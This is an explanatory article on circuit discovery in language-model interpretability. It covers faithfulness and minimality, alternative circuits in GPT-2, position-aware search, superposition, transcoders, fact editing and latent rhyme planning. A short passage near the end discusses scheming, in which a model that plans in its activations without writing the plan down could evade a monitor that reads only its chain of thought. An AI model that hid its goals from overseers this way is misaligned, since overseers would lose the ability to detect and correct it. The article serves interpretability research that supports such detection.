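| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | search through blocking sets, if the test is monotonic | exponentially many in the worst case |

The toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines its nodes with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The nodes are

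$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit keeps some nodes and sets the rest to 0. It is faithful if it still outputs $x_2$ for every input.

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ outputs $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$. Removing $v_1$ leaves 0, and removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so no single component can be removed without changing the output. But removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which still outputs $x_2$.

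A greedy search that starts from the whole network does worse. It can remove $v_6$, which is always 0, but every further removal changes the output, whatever order the search follows. Hadad and colleagues give the remaining five nodes as an example of the weakest grade, but this circuit is also locally minimal. It is five times as large as necessary, and it combines three complete circuits that share no nodes ($v_1$ alone, $v_2$ with $v_4$, and $v_3$ with $v_5$), so it would be wrong to interpret the five nodes as one mechanism.

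A single greedy pass guarantees even less than repeated passes, because a component that was necessary when the search tested it may become unnecessary after later removals. ACDC makes one such pass, although it limits the damage from each removal rather than the total damage.

### When adding a component breaks a circuit

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network's test isn't monotonic, since $v_1$ is faithful but $v_1$ with $v_2$ is not. With a monotonic test, a single pass produces a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if removing it would make the current circuit unfaithful. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without that component, the larger circuit the search tested would also have been faithful without it, and the search would have removed it.

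The usual tests aren't monotonic in GPT-2 small, meaning that a circuit that passes can fail after more heads are added. Wang and colleagues' simpler IOI circuit matches the full model's logit difference more closely than their 26-head circuit does, so it could pass a test that the 26-head circuit fails.

Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that is monotonic by construction. To pass, a circuit must match the model on every input in a continuous region, for every combination of activations that the excluded components can take from a region at least as large. If a circuit passes, any larger circuit that contains it also passes, because adding a component fixes that component at its true activation, which the test already covered.

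Proving that a circuit stays accurate under small changes to the input requires software that checks a network's output over that whole region of inputs, which currently restricts the method to small networks. Hadad and colleagues used image models with 8 to 72 components. On the largest, a search that included this proof took about 50 minutes on average. A search that checked only sample images took a quarter of a second, but its circuits stayed accurate across the whole region in only 46.5% of cases, and in 9.5% on the smallest model.

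### Circuits and the sets that break them

A blocking set is a set of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit in the model. Under a monotonic test, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set, and the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every faithful circuit.

The eight-head model illustrates this if we leave out a1 and a2, whose opposing effects would make the test non-monotonic. To bring the score below 10, a researcher has to remove either d1 or both b1 and c1. Taking one head from each of these blocking sets gives the two smallest circuits, d1 with b1 and d1 with c1. Head d1 is in every faithful circuit, so it forms the smallest blocking set on its own.

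Hadad and colleagues use this relationship to estimate how small a circuit could be. They remove every small set of components, note which sets break the model when removed, and compute the smallest set that includes at least one component from each of those. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. On a digit classifier with 31 neurons, where they tested sets of up to three, some circuits from the single greedy pass were exactly this size, so in those cases the search had found the smallest possible circuit. Testing every set of up to three heads is also feasible in GPT-2 small, but the guarantee would not apply without a monotonic test.

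### Counting every explanation of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested every candidate explanation of very small networks and counted the valid ones. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute XOR and contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each one's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

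The 85 circuits need not be minimal, so some may be smaller circuits with dispensable parts added. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not yield a single explanation either. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may have fewer alternatives for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models.

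### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They learned a mask over the model's connections for the IOI task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, about twice as many as random selection would give. Twenty circuits found this way have just 11 connections in common.

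Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active in normal operation, not dormant backups. Their evidence is mainly about what each circuit can do alone, which doesn't establish how much the intact model relies on it. Removing either circuit cuts accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though most of the other circuit is still there. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the other circuit.

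Other results point to the 11 connections that all twenty circuits share, which are over 90% accurate by themselves. Three of them form a path from the input through the first MLP and Negative Name Mover 10.7 to the output, and this path alone is 86.7% accurate. Head 10.7 lowers the logits of names it attends to, so it may simply lower the repeated name's logit twice, which would be a much cruder algorithm than the one Wang and colleagues traced. When Chen and colleagues excluded these three connections, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find good circuits when they ran it separately on prompts where the repeated name comes first and prompts where it comes second. Whether the path is indispensable depends on whether a researcher treats the two kinds of prompt as one task or two.

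The variety of circuits also depends on how strictly the search defines the behaviour. With another mask-learning method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the search scored circuits only on giving the right answer, and by 34% when it scored them on matching the model's whole output distribution. ACDC uses the stricter criterion, but its circuits still varied when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 connections and had 174 in common.

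### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt grouped the words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

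The circuits look specialised when compared by their connections. In every model, two circuits for the same band overlap slightly more than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the overlaps are 38.5% and 36.6%. Circuits for rarer words also tend to have more connections in the four larger models.

Their performance gives little support for specialisation. The researchers began with the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions and added those it had selected for only one band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. The researchers also replaced the final position's residual stream with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same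 band.

The connections common to all five conditions recover 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Those selected in at least three of the five recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit can therefore miss a computation that the circuits share. The paper's explanation is that small differences in the input determine which of several nearly interchangeable routes ACDC selects. A separate gradient-based ranking supports this, since most of the connections unique to one band fall below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size.

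To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model must copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and give an answer it memorised during training after the other. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

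The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference that researchers built into a small model, but they might miss weaker competition between mechanisms in a pretrained model. ACDC's circuits also don't distinguish token positions or features within a component, so they could hide specialisation at that level. The main result comes from one model family and an artificial task, though a smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The paper doesn't establish that the models contain several independent pathways, since noise in the search and several equally valid small circuits could also explain the findings. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

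### Checking components or connections

The accuracy of a circuit can depend heavily on which connections a researcher keeps when testing it. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected, while a source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. In a source-level evaluation, information can therefore also travel along connections the search rejected.

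In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, evaluating the connections common to all five conditions at source level raises their accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to 97%. So a source-level evaluation can make a badly incomplete set of connections look almost perfect. It also can't distinguish two circuits that use different connections from the same components.

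Most circuit studies evaluate whole components, as Wang and colleagues did with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. This evaluation provides evidence about the heads but doesn't test which connections between them matter.

### One circuit containing several mechanisms

A search can also merge different mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means matching the full model and 0 means matching the model with everything ablated. Circuits found for each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, so the mixed circuit looked at least as good. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the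 boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

This may also happen within a task. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. When only one circuit works on both variants, one mechanism could include the other, so the seven pairs where neither did are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

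These findings are compatible with those from the copying task, where the researchers changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues made larger changes to the prompts. Even so, all nine pairs worked in both directions in the task most similar to copying, which asks the model to continue a repeated sequence.

### When one circuit is enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations need not matter in practice. Any circuit is good enough if it lets someone reliably predict the model's answers on similar prompts, or change them by altering a known component. Finding one sufficient circuit also shows that a small part of the model can do the task.

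Finding one circuit through the search doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that reproduces a model's decisions on loan applications and contains nothing that represents the applicant's sex. Another circuit in the same model could still use that information and agree with the first on every application the auditor tried. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence about the rest of the model, such as whether decisions change when only the applicant's sex does.

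Knowing one circuit is also not enough to disable a behaviour, which requires a blocking set. Removing b1 from the eight-head model does nothing while c1 remains. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern for the three-connection path through head 10.7. Cutting any one connection in the intact model left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. The first cut already breaks the path, so it is hard to explain why a second cut matters, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. An engineer could instead remove every connection that appears in any of the twenty IOI circuits, but that would mean removing 7,382 connections, over a fifth of the model's total, and would probably damage much else that the model does.

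Without monotonicity, removing more components can restore a behaviour that an earlier removal disabled. Removing $v_1$ from the XOR network stops it from outputting $x_2$, but removing $v_3$ and $v_5$ as well restores the correct output, because $v_2$ and $v_4$ can then compute it without interference. An engineer who disables a behaviour and later prunes or retrains the model would therefore have to test for the behaviour again.

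## What is lost by searching over layers, heads and positions?

The XOR network's designers built it from six nodes, so a search over its nodes tests the units it computes with, but nobody designed GPT-2's algorithms to fit its heads. Layers, heads and token positions are easy to alter because the software keeps their outputs separate. A search over them relies on locality, the assumption that a few of these units produce the behaviour and that the boundaries between units match the divisions in the computation. This assumption can fail even when a model's components never interact.

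### What a layer sweep measures

After $\ell$ layers, the residual stream at position $t$ is a sum:

$$z_\ell^{(t)} = z_0^{(t)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attn}_k^{(t)} + \text{mlp}_k^{(t)}\right)$$

Patching the stream replaces the whole sum, including the starting value $z_0$. In the TransformerLens search for the IOI circuit, only the second name differs between the prompts, so restoring the stream there before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one, and recovery is exactly 1 before the model has computed anything. It stays high over the next few layers, where the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads detect that the name is a repeat. The sweep doesn't show their contribution, because the restored stream already contains all the information they use. Recovery at that position falls around layers 7 and 8, because by then the S-Inhibition Heads have copied the signal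 to the last token and restoring the earlier position comes too late to correct it.

The sweep shows when information moves from one position to another. Someone who concluded from it that the model detects the repeat in layers 7 and 8 would study the heads that move the signal and discard the heads that produce it. Patching a single attention or MLP output replaces only one term of the sum, but it can still attribute an earlier component's effect to the patched one, because a clean S-Inhibition output already contains the Induction Heads' result.

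*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) tries to separate what a component learned from what it receives from earlier components by copying weights instead of activations. It uses a base model and a version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Copying a component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model brings along everything the fine-tuned model computed before that point. Copying the component's weights brings only what the component itself learned, because it still has to work on the base model's inputs.

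Their tasks are instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. A long answer has no single right token to score, so they score an internal state instead. They subtract the residual stream on prompts without the instruction from the stream on prompts with it, and average the differences to get a direction $v$ in the middle-to-late layers. If $F(M)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s stream and $v$, the effect of transplanting component $c$ is the average over prompts of

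$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out MLP neurons in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had large effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues traced the inputs of the top 20 heads back through the model. Across six tasks, the neurons they reached overlapped by 35% on average with those found by weight patching, which supports the idea that the early neurons feed the heads.

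The test probably exaggerates the contrast, though. A middle-layer head that has learned to respond to a new signal will score near zero in a base model that doesn't produce the signal, just as denoising misses the inputs of an AND gate. Sun and colleagues also transplant all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four sets, because heads in some models share the other two. Weight patching also can't find a component that was already in place before the extra training, so Sun and colleagues define a "source" relative to the two models they compare.

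The effects of the early neurons aren't additive. Ablating a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Testing every neuron exactly is also slow, taking about 20 days on three GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate takes 28 seconds but agrees with the exact test on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

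### Adding up over positions

The published IOI circuit gives a position for each head, but automated searches usually drop this information. They add up a connection's scores over all positions and then either keep the connection at every position or remove it entirely.

Adding up a connection's scores across tokens causes two kinds of error. A connection that scores +5 at one token and −5 at another has a total of 0, so the search discards it. A connection that scores 0.5 at each of 15 tokens has a total of 7.5, so it outranks one that scores 6 at the only token where it matters. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They scored connections with edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching's linear estimate to connections, and compared rankings that combined the same scores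 in different ways.

| Comparison of rankings | Difference in the top 1% of connections | Difference between samples of prompts, same method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: adding absolute scores, or letting opposite signs cancel across positions | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Overestimation: adding absolute scores, or taking the highest score at any position | 17.5% | 3.6% |

About one in six of the top connections therefore depends on how the search combines positions. Because all of these scores are linear estimates, the comparison shows how much that choice matters but not which ranking is closest to the true effects.

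Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP, scores each connection separately at each position. Attention makes this harder because a head at one position reads from earlier ones. PEAP splits each link between positions into three connections: the query, which determines what the head looks for from its current position; the key, which determines how well an earlier position matches; and the value, which the head copies from that earlier position. PEAP replaces one of these with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and uses a gradient to estimate how the change affects the final score.

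Prompts of different lengths pose another problem, since the seventh token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, using what they call a schema, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and average the totals over prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the schemas, sometimes with information about which tokens most affected the studied model's output.

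"Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery" compares position-aware and position-blind circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The position-aware circuits matched the model's predicted token with far fewer connections, and with orders of magnitude fewer on Greater-Than. Part of that reduction follows from the definition, because a position-blind circuit must include each of its connections at every position.

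In the Greater-Than results, small circuits were also less faithful when the schema was too coarse. Without information about important tokens, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. With that information, it separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-designed schema did, and the difference in faithfulness from the human schema was no longer significant. Scores can still cancel inside a span, so a schema only helps if it separates the tokens where the model does different things. For example, if a model chose a rhyme at the end of one line of verse, that choice would be easy to miss if the token shared a span with the rest of the line. Haklay and colleagues also require every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, which rules out most free-form text.

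### Smaller than a head, or spread over several

Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers and writes them into the stream through its output weights. Patching the head replaces all 64 at once, even if they carry several kinds of information. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads write both which name is repeated and where it occurs. If two such signals had opposite effects on the score, testing the whole head would hide them, just as testing layer A hides a1 and a2 in the eight-head model.

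The reverse is also possible, with one piece of information spread over many units. Interpretability researchers call a property that a model represents, such as "this text is in French", a feature. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons, for instance, can represent three features 120 degrees apart:

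$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads a feature by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. When only $f_2$ is present, the readings are 1 for $f_2$ and −½ for each of the others, and a nonlinear function can set the negative readings to zero. This works well if the features rarely occur together. Ablating the first neuron removes all of $f_1$ and a quarter of $f_2$ and $f_3$, while ablating the second removes three quarters of $f_2$ and $f_3$ and none of $f_1$. Neither neuron corresponds to $f_2$ or $f_3$, so no search over single neurons can isolate them.

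*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to interpret, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The paper instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes a feature circuit as a directed graph that connects the features that cause a given output.

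*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output using sparse features instead of the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. One feature can therefore represent a computation that the model spreads over several layers, which a search by layers would split into several weaker effects.

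Feature circuits can also show what information a component carries. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first retrieve "Texas" and then "Austin". A search over heads can show that some information moves from the position of "Dallas" to the last token. Anthropic's researchers found features for Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

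The gain in detail has a cost, because the transcoder's features don't fully reproduce the MLP:

$$\text{MLP output} = \text{sum of feature contributions} + \text{error}$$

Anthropic's graphs include the error as separate nodes, which have effects but no interpretation. When Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with its largest transcoder and left out the error, the model's top prediction stayed the same only about half the time. The graphs also hold each head's attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so they show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For IOI, this would leave out much of how the S-Inhibition Heads work, since they change where the Name Movers attend. A dictionary can also contain features that the original model doesn't use, and the usual summary scores are often too crude to detect this.

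### A patch that works through an unused route

Another way to look inside a component is to search for the direction along which patching changes the output most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

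$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$. The network doesn't use the first hidden value, the second is always zero, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input is 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
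| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $h_1 + h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along a direction changes only the activation's component in that direction. In the last row, the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ becomes 5 while their difference stays at 1, so $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$. The patch uses a value that nothing reads to activate a normally inactive connection, yet the output changes exactly as it would if the patch had found where the network stores $x$.

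Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching along one direction in the MLP of layer 8 shifted the model's preference between the names, but patching the whole MLP's activations did not. A coarse search would have been right to discard this MLP but wrong to discard layer A of the eight-head model. So when patching part of a component has an effect and patching all of it does not, the parts' effects may cancel, or the partial patch may act through an artificial route. One way to tell which is to remove from the patch whatever later layers can't read. In the toy network, this leaves only $h_2$, and the effect disappears.

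Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Part of the difficulty is deciding when a connection is unused, because one that is inactive on every IOI prompt may be active on other text. In that case, the patch would have found a real mechanism that belongs to a different task.

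### The case for single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the view that neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in early image models. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron used that combination. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

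Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Without looking at its output, this mix of prompts seems arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning in most layers. A search could therefore group neurons by what they write instead of by layer, which might put fewer opposing effects in the same group.

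Single neurons also work well in some circuit searches. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. Using neurons avoids having to train an autoencoder and avoids its reconstruction error.

The number of neurons in use at one time may still be a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In each of the four dense model families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest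 Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000, which form about 41 billion pairs. Those figures are for predicting ordinary text, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as it did in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

Superposition could also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons write into a stream of 768 numbers. If Linsefors is right, a sweep over the residual stream mixes together far more features than a search over neurons does.

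These findings weaken the case for learned dictionaries more than they strengthen the case for searching by layers and heads. They concern MLP neurons and don't show that an attention head has a single job. An interpretable neuron can also have too small an effect for a search to keep it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate.

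### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

If a search finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there ought to work better than changing them elsewhere. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) followed this reasoning in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the encoding of a subject such as "Space Needle", restored clean activations at one place at a time, and measured how far this restored the right answer. This form of denoising, called causal tracing, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token. They then rewrote the weights of one such MLP, and the model gave the new answer they had chosen.

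Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing, for each fact, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The tracing results gave no useful guidance on which MLP to edit when replacing one fact with another. Knowing which layer they had edited predicted success far better. They also tried several other versions of the editing problem, and tracing effects were related to edit success in only one, where the edit had to make the model give the original answer even with noise added to the subject. That task is close to what causal tracing measures, and even there the choice of layer was the better predictor.

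An edit can succeed in a layer that contributes little to recalling the fact. One reason is that it only has to add a strong enough signal somewhere that later layers will use, even if the model originally retrieved the fact elsewhere. More specifically, Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit that changes an MLP's weights along one direction can work through the same kind of normally inactive pathway as their patch.

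Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at each set of locations and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. A successful edit at the location a search selected is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right location, unless an equally thorough search for edits fails at other locations.

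Better localization can still help make an edit last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared components chosen for their effect on the output with components that look up the fact. Edits to the look-up components held up better when the researchers changed the question format or tried to retrain the model on the removed information. This fits the distinction between producing information and carrying it, because changing a component that only carries a fact leaves the fact available by other routes.

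Hase and colleagues' result therefore counts against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but not against every kind of localization. The test of success matters because a model can stop giving an answer while retaining the knowledge behind it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

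## Could the search miss a model planning ahead?

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance and write towards it. If the model never mentions this plan, only its activations can reveal the plan. Researchers call this latent or implicit planning and divide it into two stages. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word, or a property such as its sound, before writing that word. In backward planning, it uses this representation to choose words that lead up to the later word.

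*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) connects latent planning with scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. In past experiments, researchers caught models scheming by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. A model that can plan without writing the plan down might evade a monitor that reads only text. Inspecting the activations could help, but only if the search finds the components that hold the plan. Most of the evidence for latent planning comes from rhyming couplets, where the first line restricts how the second can end long before the model writes the last word.

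### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the choice of "rabbit" back through the model with a cross-layer transcoder. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line-break token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

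Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with its last word, which is evidence of backward planning. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding "green" at one position at a time, which had an effect only at the line break. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

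Checking only whether the couplet still rhymed would have missed the plan, because when "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". The Anthropic researchers avoided this problem because they started from one particular word.

### Five heads that single-head tests missed

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching to look for planning in 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each test used two prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, which I'll call the rhyme word.

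One pair contrasts "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with the same line ending in "fear". Ma and Rui patched activations from the "fear" prompt into a run on the "fright" prompt and let the model finish the couplet. They counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 lines for each of five pairs, so every rate below is based on 100 lines.

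Ma and Rui started with a coarse search, patching the whole residual stream at one position and one layer. In Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, patching at the rhyme word in the early layers redirected most rhymes, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching at the line break began to work, and it peaked at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of rhymes. They call this a handoff, because later tokens now depend on the line break for the rhyme. Patching at the comma between the two positions had almost no effect at any layer.

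Next they looked for the heads responsible by patching the output of one head at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45. No single head had a measurable effect. A strict coarse-to-fine search would have ended there, having found a layer and a position that clearly mattered but no head to explain why. They could not test every combination of heads either, because the 608 heads in those layers form about 681 billion sets of five.

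Ma and Rui made more progress by considering where the information had to come from. If the line break receives the rhyme from the rhyme word, some heads at the line break must attend to that word. They ranked the heads by their attention to the rhyme word, and three had nearly all their attention on it: 30.4 (0.99), 28.14 (0.97) and 28.15 (0.95). They then patched the highest-ranked heads at the same time.

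| What they patched at the line break | Rhymes redirected, ordinary patching | Rhymes redirected, path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Top one, two or three heads | near 0% | – |
| Top five heads | 46% | 57% |
| Top ten heads | about the same as five | 47% |
| Top fifteen heads | – | 32% |
| Whole residual stream at layer 33 | 63% | – |

Ordinary patching takes each head's output from the full "fear" run. For path patching, they reran the "fright" prompt with only the rhyme word's residual stream replaced and recorded the chosen heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged "fright" run. This isolates the route from the rhyme word through the heads to the line break. The top five heads, which also include 30.5 and 28.29, recover 90% of the effect of replacing the whole stream.

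Patching random sets of heads redirected no rhymes, and neither did patching heads chosen for attending to the comma. Patching MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect. Ma and Rui tested whether merely disrupting the model could redirect rhymes by patching in zeros, or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both controls redirected rhymes at rates near zero, but Ma and Rui report them only for patches at the rhyme word.

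Five pairs of prompts is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that other rhymes might involve other heads. The evidence for the handoff itself is stronger. Ma and Rui also used 1,000 prompts covering ten rhymes to compute steering vectors, which are average differences between activations on two kinds of prompt. When they added these vectors at the line break in layers 30 to 40, they redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes.

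The jump from almost nothing with three heads to 46% with five looks like a strong interaction, but part of it could come from the score. Suppose the log-odds of the new rhyme start at −10 and each head adds exactly 2. With $k$ heads patched, the share of redirected lines is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2k - 10)}},$$

which gives 0.03%, 0.2%, 1.8%, 12% and 50% for one to five heads. These invented heads don't interact at all on the log-odds scale, yet a sample of 100 lines would usually show nothing for the first two. Measuring the probability of rhyming words directly, instead of counting sampled lines, might therefore have revealed single heads in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui report only counts for these tests, so their results can't separate an interaction from an insensitive score.

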